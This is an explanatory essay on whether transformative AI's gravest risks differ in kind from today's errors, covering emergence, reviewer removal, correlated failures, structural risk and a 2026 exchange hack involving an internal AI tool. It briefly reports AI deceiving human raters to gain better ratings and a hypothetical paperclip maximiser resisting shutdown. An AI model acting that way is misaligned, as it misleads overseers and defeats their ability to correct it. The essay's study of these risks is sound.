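# Are the risks of transformative AI different in kind from today's AI problems?

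## Transformative AI and the usual ways of describing its risks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Writers on AI safety and AI policy use the term when discussing the technology's serious risks, but they disagree about how to identify those risks. Some start from failures that AI already produces, such as car crashes, biased decisions and fraud, and ask how bad these could become. Others hold that transformative AI would change the society in which these failures happen, and that the worst dangers would come from that change.

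### A definition by effects

The usual definition of transformative AI, from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the subject a priority, and he wanted to know how many people a development in AI would affect, and how deeply. He compared it to these two revolutions because he thought each had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

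Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which any of three developments would satisfy. The first is AI systems that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. The second is AI systems that can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition. Neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, a machine able to do most jobs would meet the detailed definition even if law or custom kept it idle, but it would not meet the broad one until society had changed.

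AI's effect on labour is the easiest to picture. Cash machines did not put all bank tellers out of work, because the tellers had other tasks to move to. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, contrasts cash machines with a machine that also runs the bank's computers, contributes to its strategy and advises its customers, for less than people would cost. It is hard to see why a bank with such a machine would employ anyone.

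Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system need not resemble a human to qualify. Two older terms do compare AI with human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any intellectual task that a human can, and a superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Karnofsky expected that either would probably count as transformative, but he wanted a term that also covered narrower systems. An AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up discovery enough to transform the economy, even if it lacked emotions, consciousness and many ordinary human abilities. Defining transformative AI by its effects lets people ask what would happen to jobs, armies and governments without first settling whether the machine thinks.

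Readers tend to underrate the size of the change. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. The organisation's note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

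Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the word "transformative" had become too loose and separated three levels of transformation. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky's term corresponds to this last level, and the dispute over AI's gravest risks is mostly about it. The lower levels are still useful because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think existing techniques could already reach the lowest one, for instance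 if widely applied to surveillance. Terms such as "human-level AI" draw attention away from that possibility.

### Accident and misuse

People who discuss harm from AI usually divide it into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend, while misuse risk is the risk of harm from a person using an AI system for a harmful purpose. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give the example of an accident in which a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Their examples of misuse include deepfakes (realistic but synthetic images, video or audio), which a fraudster can use for phishing, or tricking people into handing over passwords or money.

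Accidents and misuse suggest different remedies. To prevent accidents, engineers try to make systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into how they behave, and robust, so that they don't fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. Remedies for misuse are directed at people, and include reviewing research before publication, keeping powerful tools from those likely to abuse them, and punishing offenders.

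Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both headings focus on the last step in the chain of causes. The test is whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. A more careful engineer or a car that saw better might have prevented the crash, and the phishing might not have happened if the fraudster had lacked the tool or the motive. Both explanations trace the harm to one system or person, which is often accurate and is convenient for anyone who has to assign blame or order a repair. However, dividing harms into those somebody meant and those nobody meant does not quite capture every kind of cause. A system can behave exactly as intended, in the hands of people who mean well, and still lead to harm by changing their incentives and circumstances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for a "structural" perspective to cover such cases.

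### Extrapolation and learning from accidents

Both headings lend themselves to extrapolation, which means taking a present failure, keeping its cause fixed, and increasing its frequency, reach or severity. In the simplest form, the expected harm in a year is the number of uses multiplied by the rate of failure per use and the harm per failure. If a thousand driverless cars have two collisions a year, a million of them, operating in the same way on the same roads, should have about two thousand.

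Extrapolating from today's problems can involve more than multiplying them. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes a future in which driverless cars are everywhere and their vision systems fail in extreme weather, so that many cars crash at once, further damaging road networks and supply chains. Multiplying today's collisions would miss this because it treats each crash as independent. The cause would still be a vision system misreading the road, so better vision and more rigorous testing in bad weather would still help. The chapter also extrapolates from deliberate attacks. Researchers have fooled an image model into classifying a stop sign as a yield sign by altering the picture imperceptibly, and the same technique would endanger many more lives once hospitals and transport systems relied on such models.

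Karnofsky's essay *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes, rejects the view that AI will mainly speed up science and technology, so that people keep doing the same things, good and bad, only more and faster. On that view, society needs no preparation beyond what would be sensible anyway. Karnofsky's main objection is that AI systems might come to have goals of their own, though he calls the view a good starting point.

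In most fields of safety, competent people routinely study past failures. Commercial aviation is the standard example. Investigators study accidents, in which people die or aircraft are substantially damaged, and also incidents, in which the risk of an accident rose but no serious harm followed. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out at once and an accident if it burns them first. Investigators record both in a shared database, and designers and trainers correct what went wrong. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That figure also reflects decades of better equipment and training, so it cannot show how much the database alone achieved, though few would dispute that studying accidents and incidents helped.

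McGregor built the AI Incident Database on this model. At its launch it held more than a thousand reports, including one about a user whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A company about to release a translation feature can look up the case and could, for example, label its output clearly as machine translation. This method depends on the next failure resembling the last one closely enough for the lesson to transfer. That is already harder to count on with AI than with aviation, because aircraft operate in one well-defined setting and AI is used in every kind of setting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the AI databases lack the specialist investigators that aviation relies on.

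Extrapolation also assumes that people survive disasters and can learn from them. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), observed that people formed their attitudes to danger by trial and error, through long experience with predators, epidemics, car crashes and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl. An existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, allows no second trial. This is a strong argument against waiting for a disaster before acting. It is a weaker argument against extrapolation, because an unrepeatable catastrophe could still have a familiar cause and follow many smaller accidents that people could learn from.

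### How the question arose

For a long time, people who worried about extreme outcomes from AI had no accidents to extrapolate from. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry from nineteenth-century fiction and essays to the mathematician I. J. Good, who gave it its classic form in 1965. Good started from an imagined machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, rather than from a fault in the computers of his day. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

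In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, and only later did it turn to the safety problems such AI would pose. During that decade he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the worry in terms of decision theory, treating an advanced AI as an agent that pursues some goal as effectively as it can. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience.

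Most AI researchers had meanwhile turned away from long-term questions. Baum (2018) recounts in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that early predictions of human-level machines failed, the field entered a muted phase known as the AI winter, and researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to regard talk of the far future as bad for their reputation. When those systems began to work well in the 2010s, just as Bostrom's book appeared, the two outlooks came into public conflict. The AI researcher Kate Crawford called the fear of superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms were already building into the workplace and the justice system, and her fellow researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On the other side, anyone who counts future lives equally with present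 ones, and expects vastly more of them, can find almost any present-day AI problem trivial. Baum named the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and urged them to unite around a shared concern for AI's effects on society.

Others doubted that there were two coherent camps to unite. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the apparent disconnection between the two sets of issues a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the labels apart. "Near-term" and "long-term", they found, run together four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and they can come apart. AI systems already in use might change norms of privacy for generations, or entrench an inequality that nobody can later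 reverse, and a division into two camps leaves such cases with no obvious owner. (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, by contrast, set racial and gender bias in AI aside as reversible, so even the same researcher's papers do not quite agree on how lasting today's harms could be.)

The labels also led people to rebut claims that others had not made. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on it arriving soon.

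The analysis did not end the division, which now runs mainly between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far they engage with the other side, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Disengagement here mostly means silence, since the class includes papers that never mention the other field, and only 32 papers were openly hostile. A study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which the University of Zurich announced in 2025, found that people who hear warnings of catastrophe remain alert to present harms, which is evidence against the charge that such warnings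 distract the public. It does not settle whether research on catastrophic risks draws money away from research on present harms.

Throughout, the argument has been about which problems deserve attention first. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions classify harms by when they might arrive, what sort of system they would come from, how certain they are and how severe they would be. None of the dimensions covers how a harm would come about, and we can't infer from a harm's timing whether its cause is familiar.

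The question is whether the gravest risks of transformative AI are today's errors, biases, frauds and accidents on a larger scale, or whether they differ in kind. They would differ in kind if they arose from different causes, to which today's data and safeguards do not apply.

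## What it means for a risk to differ in kind

Extrapolating risk from a thousand driverless cars to a million works only if the roads, the weather and the people around the cars stay much the same. Every estimate of this type assumes that some background conditions will hold, and one of the most important is that people review most decisions that matter. Writers who think some risks of transformative AI differ in kind expect it to change these background conditions.

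### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Present estimates of AI risk, and present safeguards, rest on background conditions.
2. Transformative AI would change some of these conditions.
3. Some harms depend on these conditions and not on a system failing.
4. Therefore, some risks of transformative AI cannot be read off present failures.

Estimates depend on background conditions almost by logical necessity, because anyone measuring a failure rate has to do so under particular conditions. Which conditions a particular estimate depends on is an empirical question. For example, the collision rate of driverless cars depends heavily on the roads and hardly at all on the price of wheat.

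Whether transformative AI would change the conditions that matter is an empirical question that nobody can settle yet. By definition, it would bring a transition as large as the industrial revolution, so some of them would almost certainly change, but the definition doesn't specify which. If AI took over most jobs but people still checked medical, financial and military decisions, many of today's risk estimates would still hold.

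Whether harm can occur without any system failing is also an empirical question. A few well-documented cases would show that it can. A sceptic may reply that anyone who looks hard enough will find a failure behind every harm, either by a machine or by the person who relied on it.

The conclusion that some risks differ in kind does not show that they are the most serious ones, which would take a separate comparison of their size. It also does not make them unpredictable, since a forecaster who cannot learn much from today's AI failures might still learn something from industries that dismissed their inspectors.

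### Better systems, more harm

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides one million claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Staff who review the decisions catch 90% of the errors, which leaves 1,000 uncaught. Some years later the system decides ten million claims a year and gets only 0.2% wrong, but automatic checks have replaced the reviewers and catch only 20% of the errors. That leaves 16,000 uncaught, so the harm is sixteen times greater even though the system makes errors one fifth as often.

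| | At first | More use, reviewers stay | More use, reviewers gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share wrong | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

Someone who extrapolated from the early years and correctly predicted both the growth in use and the gain in accuracy would have arrived at the middle column. In the simple formula for expected harm, the harm per failure looked constant, but it depended on the reviewers' work.

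The figures are imaginary, but greater reliability could easily lead to the reviewers' removal. A reviewer who finds an error in every 500 claims seems less worth paying for than one who finds an error in every 100. Making up for the reviewers' absence through accuracy alone would be hard. To get back to 1,000 uncaught errors, the system would have to be wrong only once in 8,000 decisions, a further sixteenfold improvement.

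Failures can also do more harm when they happen together. Suppose a hundred hospitals each use different diagnostic software, and each hospital's software has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number is one a year. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%, and the chance that all hundred fail in the same year is one in 10<sup>200</sup>. If all the hospitals instead use a single model with the same 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is still one a year, but on average the software fails at every hospital in one year out of a hundred and at none in the other ninety-nine.

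The average harm is greater when the hospitals share a model, because harm does not simply add up from hospital to hospital. An ambulance can take patients from a failed hospital to a working one, but when all the hospitals fail there is nowhere to take them. The background condition here is a working hospital nearby. Past records would be a poor guide to the danger, since each hospital's own failure rate is 1% either way. Across the whole group, the shared model would even look safer in most years until it failed.

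Bommasani and colleagues (2021) called the spread of the same methods across many AI applications "homogenisation", and noted that it creates single points of failure. Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that it also slows repair, because a model on which everything else depends is not easy to change. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one successful repair fixes all hundred hospitals.

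### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who warn of new dangers from advanced AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that familiar errors, frauds and accidents will become more frequent or more severe. A variant holds that many such harms could add up until society collapses. The second is that AI systems will develop new abilities or behaviours as their makers enlarge them. The third is that the relationship between AI systems and society will change, so that a system with familiar abilities does harm because of what people have handed over to it or stopped doing themselves.

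Each claim needs its own evidence. Incident counts bear on whether there will be more of the same kinds of problems, and experiments on models bear on emergence. Finding out whether the relationship between AI and society is changing requires looking at offices, courts and hospitals, and at what people there still check.

The insurer's system shows why the distinction matters. No new ability emerges in it. It does the same job as before with fewer mistakes, and the harm grows because the people around it have gone. Conversely, a model might acquire a major new ability in a laboratory that never releases it, and society would carry on as before. The two kinds of change can be linked, since reviewers may lose their jobs because a model has become able to do their work. But the argument in premises needs only a change in the relationship. A reader can therefore accept it while doubting everything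 researchers have written about emergence, and being fully convinced by that research is not in itself a reason to accept it.

### Emergence: when more is different

Emergence is a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase. The usual starting point is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay by a physicist. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the fundamental laws of nature, but he denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them, because large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would predict by simple extrapolation from a few particles.

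His first example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and back again about thirty billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the effect at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms never does it. The same laws apply to all four molecules, yet a behaviour that dominates the smallest is absent from the largest. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, thirty years before they explained it.

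Anderson was more careful about extending the point than some who have borrowed it. He accepted that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology and culture, except that it is generally easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its parts. We can learn from his examples of molecules that extrapolation can fail, but not how often it will fail for AI, let alone for the society that uses it.

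Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to the dangers of AI. In his reply to Bommasani and colleagues, he expected abilities such as hacking to appear quickly enough to allow new forms of misuse before anyone could respond. He also expected deception to emerge as models got better at planning and as developers increasingly trained them on human ratings, which a model can raise by misleading the rater. By his estimate, new capabilities had taken between six months and five years to go from first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. His worry therefore depends on how slowly institutions respond as well as on what happens inside the models.

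His series of essays *More Is Different for AI* (2022) makes the general case from four episodes in the history of the field:

- **Storage.** The idea of translating by statistics dates from 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, when storing millions of sentences had become affordable.
- **Computing power.** Deep neural networks do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, and far better when both are plentiful. Once both were plentiful, they made most of the earlier, hand-engineered work on translation obsolete.
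- **Learning from a prompt.** The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions, though nobody had trained them to do so. On one measure of translation quality, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- **Grokking.** Power and colleagues found in 2021 that a network could master its training examples in arithmetic or logic within 1,000 steps and still fail on almost every new one. After about 100,000 steps its score on new examples began to climb, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

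It seemed to Steinhardt that trends were breaking more and more often, and he concluded that anyone who extrapolates trends should extrapolate this one too. Four episodes are weak evidence for that, as he acknowledged, and recent ones come to mind more readily than old ones. The episodes also differ in type. Only two, prompting and grokking, are cases of a new behaviour appearing inside a model. In the others, cheap storage and computing power made new methods of building AI practical. To strengthen the case, he looked to other sciences and found emergence to be common, especially in biology, where a muscle, for example, can do what a single protein cannot.

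The same series also argues that findings about current systems generalise surprisingly far. In 2013 researchers discovered that tiny alterations to an image, like those to the stop sign, could fool neural networks. Neural networks then went through at least two qualitative changes, but as far as Steinhardt knew, all of them still had the weakness, and training on altered examples was still the best partial remedy. He drew a parallel with biology, where single-celled organisms share a good deal with organisms of thirty trillion cells, and where research on viruses that infect bacteria became part of the foundation of genetic engineering.

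This is good evidence that a failure can persist, and its remedy still work, when the AI systems themselves change in kind. It is weaker evidence about changes in society, such as the one involving the insurer's reviewers, because those are a matter for economics. Steinhardt attributed his confidence in machine learning to the ease of running controlled experiments, and contrasted it with economics, where experiments are hard and findings notoriously fail to carry over to new settings.

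### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues gave emergence a definition that researchers could test on language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models (quoted in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). Three-digit addition is a typical case. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, notes that Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from Anderson.

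Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has five parts and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each part right half the time, independently of the others, will produce a perfect answer about 3% of the time. If its success on each part rises to 70%, it will do so 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. The underlying skill has grown in equal steps, but the share of perfect answers has risen by 14 percentage points and then by 42. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the jumps became smooth curves when Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results on measures that give partial credit. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

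Later work has found abrupt changes on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* tracked small models on several of these, including the length and variety of the words they produced, and found that all of them changed abruptly at the same point. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites other studies in which jumps persist on continuous measures. It suggests that researchers focus more on the course of training than on model size. On this view, a model performs at chance on a hard task until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a critical value. Du and colleagues have therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that only models with low loss have. Other researchers think the word "emergent" is mistaken. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports the view of Lu and colleagues that the supposed abilities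 come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested, though nobody doubts that large models can do things that small ones cannot.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right way to estimate risk. A cyberattack with five steps succeeds only if every step does, so an attacker whose success rate on each step improves smoothly from 50% to 90% goes from almost harmless to dangerous. That jump in danger is real for the victim, even though the model's skill improved smoothly. But anyone measuring success on each step could have predicted it. To the extent that Schaeffer and colleagues are right, extrapolation works if people choose the right quantity to extrapolate, and emergence is a weaker reason to expect surprises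 than Steinhardt's essays suggested. The reviewers could still lose their jobs to a model whose abilities all improved smoothly and predictably.

### Three tests

If emergence cannot settle whether a risk differs in kind, we can instead ask three questions that the definition of such a difference suggests for any case.

- **Route.** Does the harm come about through a chain of events that present failures do not contain?
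- **Correction.** Have the people or institutions that usually notice and contain such harm gone, or lost the power to act?
- **Remedy.** Would the present safeguard still be inadequate if there were much more of it?

A risk differs fully in kind if all three answers are yes. The answers are mixed for the insurer. Its errors reach customers the same way as before, but the usual means of correcting them is gone. Making the system more accurate, the remedy that had worked until then, falls far short, although rehiring the reviewers would work. The hospitals come closer to a full difference in kind, because a single defect can now disable institutions that used to fail separately, and none of them can take in the others' patients. Keeping a second, different system in reserve would help more than having each hospital test its software twice as carefully, since much of that effort would go into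 testing the same model a hundred times.

### The Binance theft

The tests can be applied to a recent crime. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the attack from the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, on behalf of a company that did not exist. After several interviews they gave him a coding test that contained malware. On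 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the hack was that the victim had AI. The tampered download, the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were all classic techniques, and "none of it required a model". Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives AI a larger role, because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement.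 But he could have clicked on a similar advertisement while trying to install any other software.

The attack's route was therefore partly different in kind, because one of its many steps was unfamiliar. How unfamiliar depends on what the hijacked tool contributed. If it only had access to other people's machines, it served the same purpose as a stolen administrator's password. If it carried out requests that a human colleague would have questioned, the attackers benefited from a change in who does the work at Binance, which is closer to what the argument in premises predicts.

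In the Binance theft, people still noticed the problem and acted to correct it, though slowly. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), an internal alert about large transfers set off an investigation, and Binance suspended withdrawals. The suspension alone could not stop every transfer, and staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, but Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The delay came from the lack of a prepared procedure, which has little to do with AI.

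Ordinary measures appear to be enough to prevent such an attack. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Resetting one engineer's credentials in June had not been enough. Segal recommends running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use, which would have stopped the attack at the coding test. He also recommends promising employees in advance that they will not suffer for reporting a mistake they made while job-hunting. Segal sells security products, but these two measures are not among them.

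The theft was therefore mostly a familiar kind of attack, with one new link. Its size doesn't change that, because a more severe risk isn't necessarily a different kind of risk. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to turbocharge such attacks, but they would still be the same kind of attack.

### Is it only a change in parameters?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still see no need to call the difference one of kind. The insurer's uncaught errors depend on the number of decisions, the share that are wrong and the share of errors caught, and the right figures for these give 16,000. The hospital case needs one more figure, for how strongly the hospitals' failures are correlated. The sceptic can add a parameter for any other effect on society, so that a supposed difference in kind becomes a difference in degree. Anderson closed his essay with a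 version of this disagreement, in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money.

Hemingway's reply, that the difference is only one of degree, is always available, but usually only after the event, because a real parameter can be impossible to estimate from a period in which it never changed. An analyst who studied the insurer's records while the reviewers were still working there would have found that the reviewers caught 90% of errors every year. The analyst would have had no reason in those records to treat that figure as a variable, and no way to learn from them what might change it. Likewise, no amount of data from a hundred independent hospitals can show how sharing a model would affect them.

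Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers on language models have reduced emergence to sudden jumps. In the older scientific sense, emergence requires a new description that predicts a system's behaviour with fewer details, whether or not there is a jump. A physicist could in principle describe flowing water by the position and momentum of every molecule. Engineers rightly use mass and pressure instead, although the molecules still obey the same laws. A change can thus consist entirely of changes in parameters and still require a different description. The sceptic's formula therefore does not settle the practical issue for risk, which is whether the old data still predict the harm and the old safeguards still prevent it.

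This answer makes "difference in kind" depend partly on what people have measured. If insurers recorded how the share of errors caught falls as reviewers leave, they could extrapolate this danger like any other. So anyone who says that a risk differs in kind should be able to name the condition that would change and explain why people cannot estimate its effect from present records. Once somebody has measured that effect, the claim needs a new argument or has to be dropped.

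## Structural risk: harm without a malfunction or a wrongdoer

The third premise of the argument is true only if some harms occur without any system failing. The best-known account of such harms is an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe that calls for a "structural" perspective. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and circumstances, or from how these shape decisions about AI, even if nothing malfunctions and no one does wrong.

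They object to the categories of accident and misuse for a practical reason. Both direct attention to the last step before a harm, but the chain of causes is often much longer, and each earlier link is another place to intervene.

### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk has structural causes by imagining one agent behaving differently and asking how much the risk would fall. If most of it would disappear, the usual categories of accident and misuse are adequate. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay much the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

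Suppose fifty hikers cross a slope in a season, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is about 92%. Persuading one hiker to stay home lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point. Making the slope gentler, so that each hiker's chance falls to 0.5%, cuts it to about 22%. But if only one hiker crosses, keeping that person home removes the risk. The test therefore matters most for technologies that many companies or states use at once.

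The test also helps answer sceptics who trace every harm to a failure. Investigators can usually name the hiker who set off an avalanche. Even if they are right, stopping that hiker might only have meant that the next one set it off.

### How AI could change incentives

The essay's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, and the war resulted largely from defensive decisions leaders made under uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how a structural cause could work but does not prove that the railways helped cause the war.

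The main example involving AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state process enough data to find another's missiles and submarines. In a crisis, a state that feared losing its weapons this way would be under pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the resulting war might not involve AI.

Replacing a nervous leader with a calm one would leave that country's weapons just as exposed. Making the AI more reliable, which is the usual remedy for accidents, would increase the danger because more accurate tracking would leave the weapons more exposed. If the scenario is realistic, it is therefore a clear case of a risk that differs in kind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen whether the scenario is plausible.

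They see a similar danger in computer security, where many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. States would then have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis began. In the economy, AI could favour large companies and lead to monopolies, or make personal data so cheap to collect and sell that privacy erodes.

### How incentives shape AI

Existing incentives also shape decisions about AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly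 considering cutting the self-driving unit.

The counterfactual test has a mixed result here. If one engineer had insisted on leaving the brake on, the victim would probably have lived. But the pressure would have remained, and someone at Uber or elsewhere might have given in to it later, so the engineer might not have done much to prevent similar crashes.

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change such pressures, but no authority can do the same between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. If every government reasons like this, one government's fear may be enough to lead them all to adopt such weapons. States have sometimes escaped such traps, as with the Montreal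 Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but they had to agree on what the problem was, where to set limits, and how to monitor and punish violations.

### Why structural risk may have no share

Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that it may make no sense to ask how much of the total risk from AI is structural. They see structure primarily as a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate set of risks that can be added up.

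The Uber crash shows why adding up each cause's share of the harm fails. Suppose the engineers' decision and the pressure on them were both necessary for the crash. Removing either would have prevented all of the harm, so each accounts for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%. Clarke and Whittlestone think it is better to ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

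They still find it useful to group some cases. One group is AI risks with structural causes. The Uber crash is an example, and so is the way researchers gain reputation by publishing models, which spreads models that outsiders can misuse. Another group hardly looks like AI risk, because the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. This group includes the nuclear scenario and a society that copes badly with some other crisis because AI-generated misinformation has made online information hard to trust.

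In a later comment, one of the two doubted that even this much terminology was worth having, and said that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of all three. This seems right as a description of causes, but the word "structural" is still a useful reminder to check the incentives, which are easy to overlook when there is an obvious engineer or fraudster to blame.

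### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse on moral grounds too. In a January 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argues that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but he argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks the more likely culprits are fairly selfish people who will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He considers most existential risk from AI structural, "like climate change", and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they warn against estimating the share of risk that is structural, as he does.

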